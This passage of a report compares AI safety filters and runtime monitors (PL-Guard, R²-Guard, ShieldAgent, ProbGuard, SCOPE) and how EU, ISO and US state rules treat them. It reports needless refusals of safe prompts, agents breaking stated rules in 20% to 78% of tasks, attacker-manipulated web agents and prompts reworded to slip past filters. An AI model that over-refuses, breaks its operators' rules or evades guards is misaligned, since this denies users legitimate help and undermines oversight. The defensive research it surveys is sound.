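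The method is sound, and all the training and verification took about four hours of computing on graphics processors. It could prove something useful if researchers found a region that contained the vectors of most harmful texts and few harmless ones. Even then, the proof would cover only the head. The rest of the transformer determines whether a reworded threat produces a vector in that region.

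### Proofs about the filter's code

Proving things about code is now much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with researchers from the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, notes that formal verification had long been too expensive for almost everyone. A small program can check each step of the proofs, so a person doesn't need to read the 180 million lines or trust the model that wrote them, but people do have to read the statement that Claude proved.

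That statement is fairly narrow. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the test programs' entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

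Such a proof would be valuable for a safety filter, which constantly reads hostile input. If a specially built attachment crashes the filter, the system must either stop all messages or let them through unchecked. A memory error could be worse, because an attacker might use it to take control of the machine.

But a program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. For naive Bayes, a developer could also prove that the program always returns the score defined by the formula and the word table, allowing for rounding. The formula fits on one line, so an auditor can see that it is the right one. For a neural guard, the developer would have to prove that the program performs the network's multiplications and additions correctly. That would rule out some real faults, such as cutting off a message too early, but the statement to be proved would include hundreds of millions of weights that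 no one can check by reading. Either program, even if verified, would still block the school's raffle message if its table or weights led to that verdict.

A developer could also prove that no request reaches the chatbot without passing through the filter. This proof wouldn't depend on how the filter classifies requests, so it is equally feasible for a word table and a neural guard. It addresses the kind of fault that left about 50,000 of Anthropic's contractors without the company's bioweapon filters, but it would have revealed that gap only if it had covered the internal setting that turned the filters off.

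## Filters that combine neural reading with explicit probabilistic rules

Word tables are easier to prove things about, and neural guards are better at judging meaning, so several research groups have built filters that split the work between a neural model and an explicit model that anyone can read. The neural model estimates the probability of named facts, called predicates, such as "the user asks for help with fraud" or "the answer gives instructions". The explicit model then combines these probabilities into a decision.

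### How two facts become one probability

Suppose a filter's only rule is that an exchange is unsafe if the request is harmful and the answer gives usable instructions. The neural model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first condition and 0.7 to the second. If the two conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. But if usable instructions appear only in answers to harmful requests, both conditions hold whenever the second does, so the probability is 0.7. A filter that blocks above 0.6 would allow the exchange in the first case and block it in the second, even though the neural scores and the rule are the same.

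Independence is a poor assumption here, because harmful instructions usually follow harmful requests. The error grows with the length of the rule. Four facts with probability 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.41 if they are independent, but 0.80 if they always occur together. A developer who adds redundant conditions to a rule therefore lowers its computed probability and unintentionally makes it more lenient. Naive Bayes has the opposite problem, because it treats repeated evidence as additional evidence.

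Rules joined by "or" have the opposite problem. If any of eight rules can make an exchange unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of applying, the chance that at least one applies is 57% if they are independent. The filter would then block the exchange even though no single rule is likely to apply.

### PL-Guard

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues tested this design on a chatbot in *PL-Guard* (2026). They wrote the rules in ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules whose facts have probabilities. Their system works in six steps:

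1. Before the filter goes into use, the developer turns a written policy into a list of facts and a set of rules. The team wrote its rules with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand.
2. The chatbot, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters, drafts an answer.
3. The same model receives the request, the draft and one fact at a time, and has to reply "True" or "False". The program rescales the probabilities of those two tokens so that they add up to 1.
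4. ProbLog calculates the probability of each rule, multiplying the facts as if they were independent.
5. If any rule for unsafe answers exceeds 0.5, the system recommends a refusal or a rewrite. Otherwise, if any rule for needless refusals exceeds 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer. If neither happens, it recommends keeping the draft.
6. The chatbot writes the final answer with the recommendation in front of it.

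In step 5, the system looks only at the strongest rule of each kind, so many weak rules can't add up to a block.

In one published example, the chatbot had refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model assigned a probability of 0.867 to "the answer refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". Their product is about 0.54, just high enough to trigger the recommendation to answer.

The team tested the system on XSTest, with its 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe but alarming ones. A separate model from the Qwen family judged the final answers. The percentages convert to these counts:

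| Method | Unsafe prompts that got harmful help | Safe prompts refused | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 of 200 (22.0%) | 5 of 250 (2.0%) | 12 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0 of 200 (0%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) | 15 |
| Language model as judge | 12 of 200 (6.0%) | 13 of 250 (5.2%) | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 36 of 250 (14.4%) | 30 |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and refused 23 more safe prompts. If 1% of a service's prompts were unsafe and these rates carried over, PL-Guard would refuse about 166 extra safe prompts for each extra harmful answer it prevented. The real ratio should be lower, because ordinary prompts sound less alarming than XSTest's. The counts also depend on the evaluator. With a cruder evaluator that searches for set phrases, the judge's rate of harmful answers was 38.5% instead of 6.0%, though PL-Guard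 still allowed fewer harmful answers and refused more safe prompts than the judge.

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the explicit rules. PL-Guard uses 16 narrow questions about each exchange and the judge uses one broad question, so the questions alone might explain the difference. The experiment also tests each method at only one setting, and a judge with stricter instructions might have reached the same trade-off. Chatterji and colleagues did vary the number of facts. With only 4 facts, the system gave 4 harmful answers and refused 41 safe prompts, close to the result with 16. Going from 16 facts to 24 changed neither error rate.

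### Rules that connect categories of harm

An earlier system, *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), starts from the category scores that existing guards produce. Kang and Li wrote rules that connect these categories, such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe". The rules form a Markov logic network, a model that assigns a probability to every combination of true and false facts, lowering it for each rule the combination breaks.

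Suppose the neural scores are 0.7 for "self-harm" and 0.4 for "unsafe", and the only rule is that self-harm implies "unsafe". With a rule weight of 2, the network divides the probability of any combination that breaks the rule by e², or about 7.4:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | From the neural scores | After applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.180 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.120 |
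| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.057 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.280 |

The last column adds up to 0.637, of which the two "unsafe" rows contribute 0.400. The rule therefore raises the probability of "unsafe" from 40% to 63%. An auditor can follow this on paper, but the number of rows doubles with each new category. Kang and Li also built a version that handles groups of related categories separately and did about as well in 6% of the time.

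Kang and Li measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. R²-Guard averaged 0.869 over six datasets, compared with 0.772 for the first Llama Guard. The fairest comparison is with an ensemble that took the highest of the same neural scores. It averaged 0.816, so the rules added about 0.05. On ToxicChat, they report an improvement of 30.2% over Llama Guard, from 0.698 to 0.909, but the ensemble reached 0.882 without any rules.

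R²-Guard also flagged 98.7% of harmful prompts that attackers had modified to get past filters, compared with 74.7% for the ensemble. However, this test contained only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. If a rule that a category implies "unsafe" has a positive weight, as in the example above, it can only raise the probability of "unsafe". R²-Guard may therefore have done better partly because the rules raised more prompts of every kind above the fixed threshold of 0.5. The false-positive rate at that threshold would show whether this happened, but Kang and Li measured only detection in this experiment.

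### Checking an agent's actions against a rulebook

The same group applied Markov logic to agents in *ShieldAgent* (2025). Chen, Kang and Li used GPT-4o to extract rules from regulations and company policies, refined them over several rounds, and grouped them by the action they govern. Before an agent acts, the filter retrieves the rules for that action. Language models and other tools determine whether each statement in those rules is true, and a program then checks which rules the action would break.

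The filter makes its final decision by comparing the probabilities of acting and not acting. Suppose an agent is about to delete a customer's records without the customer's confirmation. The rules are that it must have confirmation (weight 2) and must delete only that customer's data (weight 1). Deleting the records satisfies only the second rule, for a total weight of 1, while doing nothing satisfies both, for a total of 3. The probability of acting is therefore e¹ / (e¹ + e³), or 12%, and the probability of not acting is 88%. The filter blocks the action if its probability is too far below that of not acting. The weights are learned from labelled examples, so a badly extracted rule can end up with little influence.

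Chen and colleagues tested the filter on runs in which attackers had manipulated a web agent, along with safe runs. These figures are averages over two kinds of attack:

| Method | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Broken rules identified | Calls to GPT-4o | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question with the full policy | 75% | 7.1% | 32% | 1 | 7 |
| One question for every rule | 82% | 16.6% | 72% | 29 | 78 |
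| GuardAgent | 83% | 12.5% | 63% | 14 | 61 |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 4.8% | 90% | 10 | 32 |

The paper's abstract reports that ShieldAgent outperformed earlier methods by 11.3%, which is its relative gain over asking about every rule. It leads the most accurate alternative, GuardAgent, by 8 percentage points. GuardAgent is an earlier system in which a language model writes the code for the checks. The reported reductions of 64.7% in calls and 58.2% in time are also relative to asking about every rule, and ShieldAgent still makes ten times as many calls as a single question would.

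Asking about every rule produced the most false positives, probably because one mistaken answer is enough to flag a run. Weighing the rules together avoids some of these errors. A list of broken rules is also more useful to an auditor than a verdict alone, and ShieldAgent found 90% of the broken rules. Results were more modest when the filter advised a working agent. On tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 23% to only 51%.

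### Predicting trouble before it happens

These filters judge what an agent has done or is about to do. An agent can also get into danger through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. For example, a household robot may turn on the stove, leave the kitchen to fetch a package and stay away too long. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates whether such a series is leading to danger.

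The developer first chooses the relevant facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of true and false values is a state. The developer then records many runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. The resulting proportions form a Markov chain, which is simpler than an HMM because its states are visible and have names. The developer also adds one imaginary occurrence of every physically possible transition, so that rare events don't get a probability of zero.

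Suppose the stove is on. When the robot is in the kitchen, there is an 80% chance that it will next turn the stove off and finish, and a 20% chance that it will leave. When it is away, there is a 70% chance that it will return and a 30% chance that it will stay away too long. The probabilities of staying safe are then:

safe in the kitchen = 0.8 + 0.2 × safe when away

safe when away = 0.7 × safe in the kitchen

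The solutions are 93% when the robot is in the kitchen and 65% when it is away. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor does nothing while the robot cooks and intervenes as soon as it leaves the room. The monitor can either stop the robot or add a warning to the robot's instructions and let it plan again.

Wang and colleagues tested both responses in a simulated household, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

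| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and plan again | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warning cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the tasks that the agent completed without a monitor. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. The warning seems the better response for most household tasks, though one run in seven was still unsafe with it.

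The method also worked in a driving simulator, where it predicted every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violations. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

With enough recorded runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the monitor's estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. A mathematical bound shows that this guarantee takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For the driving scenarios, even a weaker version needs at least 185. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task and 30 per driving scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of their results. They present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful.

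Even with enough runs, the bound covers only errors from limited sampling. It assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If a robot that leaves to answer the door usually comes back sooner than one that leaves to carry groceries, the chain averages the two cases and mispredicts both. More runs would not correct this, but adding the reason for leaving to the list of facts might. The bound also assumes that the agent still behaves as it did in the recorded runs, but its behavior may change after an update or during an attack.

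### Sending some cases to a readable model

Another way to combine the two kinds of model is to let each handle different cases. Uddin and colleagues trained a small logistic regression, which they call a gate, to predict from the input alone whether a readable model will do nearly as well as a black box. The gate sends each input to one of the two models before either runs. They set the gate's threshold on separate labelled data, in the style of conformal risk control, so that the readable model should do too badly on no more than a set share of the cases it receives.

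Their experiments used tables of numbers, with a decision tree as the readable model and a forest of 1,500 trees as the black box. With a loose tolerance for extra error and a limit of 20%, the gate sent 66% of cases to the tree, which exceeded the tolerance in 12% of them. With a tolerance a quarter as large, the gate sent only 24% of cases to the tree. When the tree had to do at least as well as the forest, the gate sent it almost no cases, as it should when it can't identify the safe ones.

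The guarantee allows the true rate to exceed the limit at most 10% of the time. In settings where the gate routed anything, the true rate exceeded a 10% limit 21% of the time and a 5% limit 36% of the time. Part of the excess comes from leaving out settings where the gate routed nothing, since those can't exceed the limit. Another cause is probably the threshold search, which starts with the most lenient threshold and accepts the first one that passes, giving many bad thresholds a chance to pass by luck. Starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure would avoid this.

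These experiments did not apply the method to safety filtering, where its limit would be hard to use because harmful messages are rare. Suppose the gate sends 10,000 messages to a word table and 50 of them are harmful. If the table missed all 50 and judged everything else correctly, it would have misjudged 0.5% of the messages, which is within a limit of 1%. An operator would need a separate limit for harmful messages, and enough examples of them to test it. Auditors would still get a complete explanation of every decision the word table made, but none for the cases that went to the neural guard.

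### Has the opaque step only moved?

The earlier objection to Rudin's argument also applies to these rule-based filters, because the grounding is still a black box. PL-Guard's rules can be clear, but the number 0.621 for "the context is benign" comes from a 14-billion-parameter model. Hong, She and colleagues make this objection to ShieldAgent in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). They class it as a neural guard because language models retrieve and run its checks, and they conclude that it cannot guarantee an agent will follow a rule.

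They are right about guarantees, because a proof that the rules lead to the correct conclusion is only as good as the facts it starts from. But the objection is much weaker when no neural model has to supply the facts. In one of their examples, an airline's agent must not cancel a trip if the passenger has already flown part of it. The airline's database records which flights have departed, so a few lines of ordinary code can enforce the rule every time. In three collections of tasks for specialised agents, Hong and colleagues found that explicit checks could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements. Of these requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the details of a command before it runs.

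The agents broke these rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules were only in their instructions. The explicit checks prevented the violations without reducing the number of tasks completed. They sometimes increased that number, perhaps because a blocked agent learns what went wrong and tries something else. Developers should therefore get facts from a database or sensor whenever possible. This won't help with a general chatbot, since no database records whether a request is harmful.

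One of PL-Guard's failures shows what an auditor gains when a neural model does have to supply the facts. A user asked how to get another person's official record, which XSTest labels unsafe. The system let the draft answer stand, and the final answer directed the user to the relevant government office. The record of the decision contains these numbers:

| Fact or conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|
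| The request is harmful | 0.060 |
| The answer gives harmful instructions | 0.107 |
| Unsafe answer (both facts hold) | 0.006 |
| The answer refuses | 0.531 |
| The context is benign | 0.469 |
| Needless refusal (both facts hold) | 0.249 |

An auditor can see that the rules worked properly, since 0.060 × 0.107 is about 0.006, so any error must be in the two facts. The auditor can also calculate that raising "the request is harmful" to 0.95 would bring the result only to 0.10, and the answer would still pass. Both facts would have to be wrong for the decision to be wrong. The auditor could not have learned any of this from an ordinary guard's verdict token.

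But nothing in the audit record marks the case as a mistake. A probability of 0.006 looks the same whether or not the model interpreted the request correctly, and the token scores are uncalibrated, as Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge. The audit record becomes useful only after someone reads the message and disagrees with the numbers. The auditor also can't find out why the model produced 0.060. It may have failed to detect that the record belonged to someone else, or detected this but not classified it as harmful. Asking the model to explain the score would bring back the problem of explanations that don't match the real cause.

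Chatterji and colleagues also point out that the answer may have been acceptable, because it sent the user to an authorised office. In that case, the model's reading was reasonable and the dispute is about the policy. They suggest adding facts about other people's records and about whether the user has permission. The explicit layer lets anyone see that the four facts in the table cover neither. However, the same neural model would have to judge each new fact.

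Reading the rules can reveal gaps before any failure occurs. In PL-Guard's 16-fact policy, the fraud rule applies only if the answer helps the user avoid detection. Step-by-step instructions for fraud that don't help with this would have to trigger a more general rule about wrongdoing. A reviewer can find this omission in a few minutes and correct it in one line. An auditor of a purely neural guard could find the same weakness only by trying the right prompts.

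The rules give less protection when one misunderstanding affects several facts. PL-Guard uses the same model for all 16 questions, so if the model misreads a request, it may answer most of them incorrectly. The calculation treats these answers as independent, so their agreement can make a mistaken verdict look well supported. Using different models for different facts would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar text often make similar mistakes.

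A narrow question is easier to test than a broad one. For example, a developer can collect several hundred requests for other people's records, have people label them, and measure a model's recall and calibration on that one question. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) automate part of this work for the company Plurai. Their system turns a written policy into a program in which small language models answer narrow questions and ordinary code combines the answers. One of their test policies requires a customer-support agent to escalate a case once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. The models determine whether two messages raise the same problem, and the code counts how many times it has been raised.

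When the program gets a case wrong, the system reruns the code on the recorded answers to find which answers would have had to be different for the result to be right. It then rewords the questions behind those answers, splits them into simpler ones, or changes the code. Stronger models also write new cases that the program is likely to get wrong. With the weakest model tested, the finished programs were right on 82% to 87% of cases in three tasks, compared with 56% to 60% when the same model applied the whole policy at once.

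The programs also gave more consistent answers. In a task of identifying which items on a screen a user means, their answers changed at least once over five runs in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 26% and 37% for two large reasoning models that judged the task directly. This consistency helps an auditor who wants to replay a decision, but the answers can still be wrong. The programs also ran on models with reasoning switched off, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the consistency comes from the explicit code.

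The labels used to judge correctness during development also come from a neural model. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the new cases by reading the policy, and Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on that reading. The search can also produce a program with no rules for an auditor to check. On one task with a stronger model, a single question worked best, so the program relied on one neural answer. Accuracy rose from 87% to 93%.

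## What safety standards and the law ask of a filter

A developer may need an outside body, as well as its own auditors, to accept its filter. In formal certification, an assessor examines evidence that a component meets stated requirements, then accepts or rejects it. A robustness certificate, by contrast, is a proof about a filter's decision on one input. Assessors can certify a component without such a proof, based on test results and development records. They could also reject a naive Bayes filter with an exact proof that it withstands four added words, if they judged four too few.

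### Whether a chatbot's filter is a "safety component"

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that either fulfils a safety function or would endanger property or people's health and safety if it failed. A component fulfils a safety function if the provider, the company that supplies the system, intends it to prevent or mitigate such risks.

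Read literally, the definition covers a filter meant to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for self-harm, but not one meant only to remove swearing. The same filter could be covered or not, depending on what its provider intends it to do.

The examples in the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* suggest a narrower reading, because they all involve physical equipment, such as a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area. A chatbot's answer usually does physical harm only if someone acts on it, and none of the examples involves harm of that kind, so it is uncertain whether the definition covers content filters.

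This uncertainty has little practical effect for most chatbots. A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. (A separate list covers sensitive uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure.) A general chatbot on a website is not such a product, but a talking toy could be, and a filter that stops the toy from suggesting dangerous games to a child would clearly serve a safety purpose. Intrusion detection mostly falls outside the high-risk category because the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure.

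A newer rule affects content filters more directly. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans providers from marketing AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The amending regulation lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A filter that missed most requests for such material would therefore not be adequate, even if its rules were easy to read.

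### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Three of the duties on high-risk systems bear directly on the choice of model:

- **Logging:** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Transparency:** The organisations that use the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy and known limitations.
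- **Accuracy and robustness:** The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of both. It must also resist attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

No filter has to meet these duties yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products. EU legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Operators retrain filters often, so whether an older filter must comply will largely depend on whether retraining counts as such a change.

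The Act doesn't require a readable model, and it sets no minimum recall. A neural guard with good instructions and a well-calibrated score might satisfy the transparency duty, even though nobody can interpret its weights.

How the Act applies depends partly on the type of model. A list of hand-written patterns may fall outside the Act, because the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. If a high-risk system involves no training, the Act's data-quality rules apply only to its test data. Naive Bayes, HMMs and neural guards all learn from data, so their developers must meet these rules for the training data as well.

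The amended Act also uses codes to classify assessors by the technology they are competent to examine. One code covers machine learning on text, which would include a word-count filter. Another covers generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models, which would include most guards built on a language model. The code affects who may assess a filter but doesn't change the standard the filter has to meet. Some manufacturers will be able to assess their own products if they apply official standards that cover all the requirements.

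### How functional-safety standards treat learned components

Engineers already have standards for equipment, such as an emergency stop, that must act correctly to prevent an accident. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes the basic standard, IEC 61508, as applicable to all kinds of industry. A developer first identifies the hazards, then decides which safety functions will control them and how reliable each must be. The developer designs, tests and maintains the equipment to meet those targets. At the lowest of four reliability levels, a function that acts only occasionally may fail at most 1 time in 10 when needed. Each higher level divides that limit by ten.

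The guard with the highest recall in Harsh and colleagues' comparison missed 16% of unsafe texts, so by this measure it would not reach the lowest level. The analogy is loose, because the numerical limits mainly concern random hardware failures. For software, the standard relies on careful development to prevent systematic faults, which recur whenever the same conditions do. A filter's wrong verdicts are mostly systematic, so an attacker who finds a message that gets through can usually send it again.

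IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, property, or the environment. The standard therefore suits a filter that stops an agent from overheating a boiler but is a poor fit for a hate speech filter.

The international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains how this approach can extend to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements of its own. It notes that some functional-safety standards explicitly forbid AI, and it proposes three classes:

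| Class | What developers can do | How to control the risk |
|---|---|---|
| I | Build and review the component under existing functional-safety standards | Apply those standards |
| II | Meet part of the existing standards and close the gap with other methods | Add requirements suited to the component and its use |
| III | Neither meet the existing standards nor close the gap | No sufficient method known in 2024 |

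The report also grades components by how much depends on them. A filter that can shut down equipment by itself is at A1, the most demanding level. One that only adds protection, and whose failure is not critical, is at level C. A Class III component has no recognised route to acceptance at either level. Developers can use it only at level D, where they isolate it so that it cannot affect the safety function.

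### Where a small HMM and a large guard fall

The classes depend mainly on whether engineers can understand and check a model's parameters. A model whose parameters are learned from data can still be in Class I. An HMM with five named states and 12 possible symbols has 90 probabilities: 5 for the starting state, 25 for transitions and 60 for emissions. An engineer who knows the equipment can compare each one with how the equipment behaves. If they match, the HMM is a good candidate for Class I. A monitor of the kind that van der Maas and Junges proved correct would strengthen the case.

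Warrender and colleagues' 40-state HMMs are more likely to belong in Class II, because an engineer can't check the probabilities of unnamed states. TR 5469 warns that even decision trees can become too complex to understand in real applications, so using a readable type of model doesn't guarantee Class I.

A guard with a billion parameters can't be in Class I as a whole, though the software libraries that run it can. TR 5469 gives neural networks as the typical example of models whose parameters are too complex to analyse. A guard with one narrow task could be in Class II if its developer can define the task and show, through tests and surrounding safeguards, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A guard meant to catch every harmful request in any language probably belongs in Class III, because nobody can write a complete specification to test it against. TR 5469 describes the same difficulty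 with detecting all pedestrians, which requires developers to foresee cases such as a person in a wheelchair, and "all harmful requests" is a much vaguer category than "all pedestrians". A naive Bayes filter meant to catch all harmful requests would also lack a complete specification, even though anyone could read its probability table.

One remedy in the report is to have a simple non-AI function enforce the safety limits. This function can restrict the AI component to safe actions or take over when something goes wrong. A neural guard could then be an extra layer whose failure is less critical. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that explicit checks could enforce most of the requirements for specialised agents.

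A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in the spring of 2026. The German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, shows that comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April. The British standards body BSI says the specification will apply to all types of AI technology unless it states otherwise, and will include specific details on machine learning. Developers of both HMMs and neural guards will therefore have to consult it.

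### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models, not the makers of filters. The three laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could appear in such a framework as a safeguard, but a spam filter would not.

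| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped third-party audits from the final version of New York's law. Illinois, by contrast, requires a developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this requirement as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves.

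None of the three laws favors one type of model. A developer may use a word table, an HMM or a neural guard as a safeguard, or no filter at all if it reduces the risk in another way. What an audit covers will therefore depend partly on what the developer has promised in its framework. If the developer promised a minimum recall on a named test, an auditor can check that figure. If it promised only to "maintain and review" a filter, the auditor may find little to check except the maintenance records.

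### Two evidence files for the same task

Suppose an AI agent operates a pressure vessel in a factory, and a filter can shut the vessel down if the agent's commands become dangerous. The European Commission gives a similar system as an example of a safety component. If the vessel needs a third-party assessment, the filter will count as high-risk from August 2028. One developer offers the HMM with 90 probabilities, which takes a sequence of commands and sensor readings as input. Another offers a guard with 8 billion parameters, which takes the agent's plan and commands as text.

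| Evidence | Small HMM | Large neural guard |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Named states and an alarm threshold | A written policy |
| Logs | Symbols, state probabilities and model version | Full text, template, settings, score and model version |
| Explanation of an alarm | The state and the readings that made it probable | A score, and perhaps written reasons that may not be the real ones |
| Accuracy | Error rates on recorded and simulated runs | Error rates on the same runs |
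| Robustness | Proof that a monitor matches the HMM on all sequences up to a set length | Results of attacks by testers |
| Main gap | Evidence that the HMM matches the real vessel | Evidence about inputs that nobody has tested |

Both developers could supply nearly everything in the first four rows today. To show with 95% confidence that its filter's failure rate is below 1 in 100, either would need to test it on 299 independent dangerous cases without a miss. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases. These figures hold only if future cases resemble the tested ones, which an attacker would try to prevent.

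The HMM's developer would still have to show that 12 symbols are enough. If two different valve commands share a symbol and only one of them is dangerous, the HMM cannot tell them apart. A proof about the HMM will not reveal this problem, but an engineer can find it by reading the list of symbols.

The guard's developer has more to explain. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design the protection against each hazard so they can verify it separately. TR 5469 points out that training data added to address one risk can change how a model handles another, so the developer would have to repeat all the tests after each correction. The developer would also need information about the base model. The amended Act requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts free and open-source components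 other than general-purpose models.

The HMM has the stronger documentation for the pressure vessel, but its documentation would be much weaker for a general chatbot. Its developer could submit complete logs and a list of every probability in the model, but no results from the current guard benchmarks, which don't include HMMs. The neural guard's developer could submit benchmark results and reports from testers who tried to break the guard.

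### Passing a process audit with a poor filter

A process audit checks whether a developer followed its stated procedures and kept the right records. A readable filter makes this easy because the developer can list the rules, record who approved each change and replay any decision exactly. None of this increases the share of harmful messages the filter catches.

Corll's 75 hand-written patterns missed about 86% of prompt injections, yet an auditor could read them all in an afternoon and reproduce every verdict. The filter could pass an audit if the developer had promised only that it would be documented and regularly reviewed.

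This objection is to audits that examine only the process, so it applies to some of the rules above more than others. IEC 61508 starts from a reliability target, and the EU's ban on intimate images requires safeguards that demonstrably work. The Act's duty of "appropriate" accuracy should also exclude a filter that misses most attacks, though the law gives no number, so an assessor would have to decide what is appropriate. The objection is strongest where developers write their own commitments, as they do under the state laws.

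An assessor can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a neural guard because nobody can trace its verdicts, which may leave the operator with a readable filter that lets far more attacks through. To avoid both mistakes, a developer could commit in advance to a minimum recall at a fixed false-positive rate and let the auditor choose the test cases, including attacks not used in development. The auditor would then also examine the records to find out why the filter missed certain cases.
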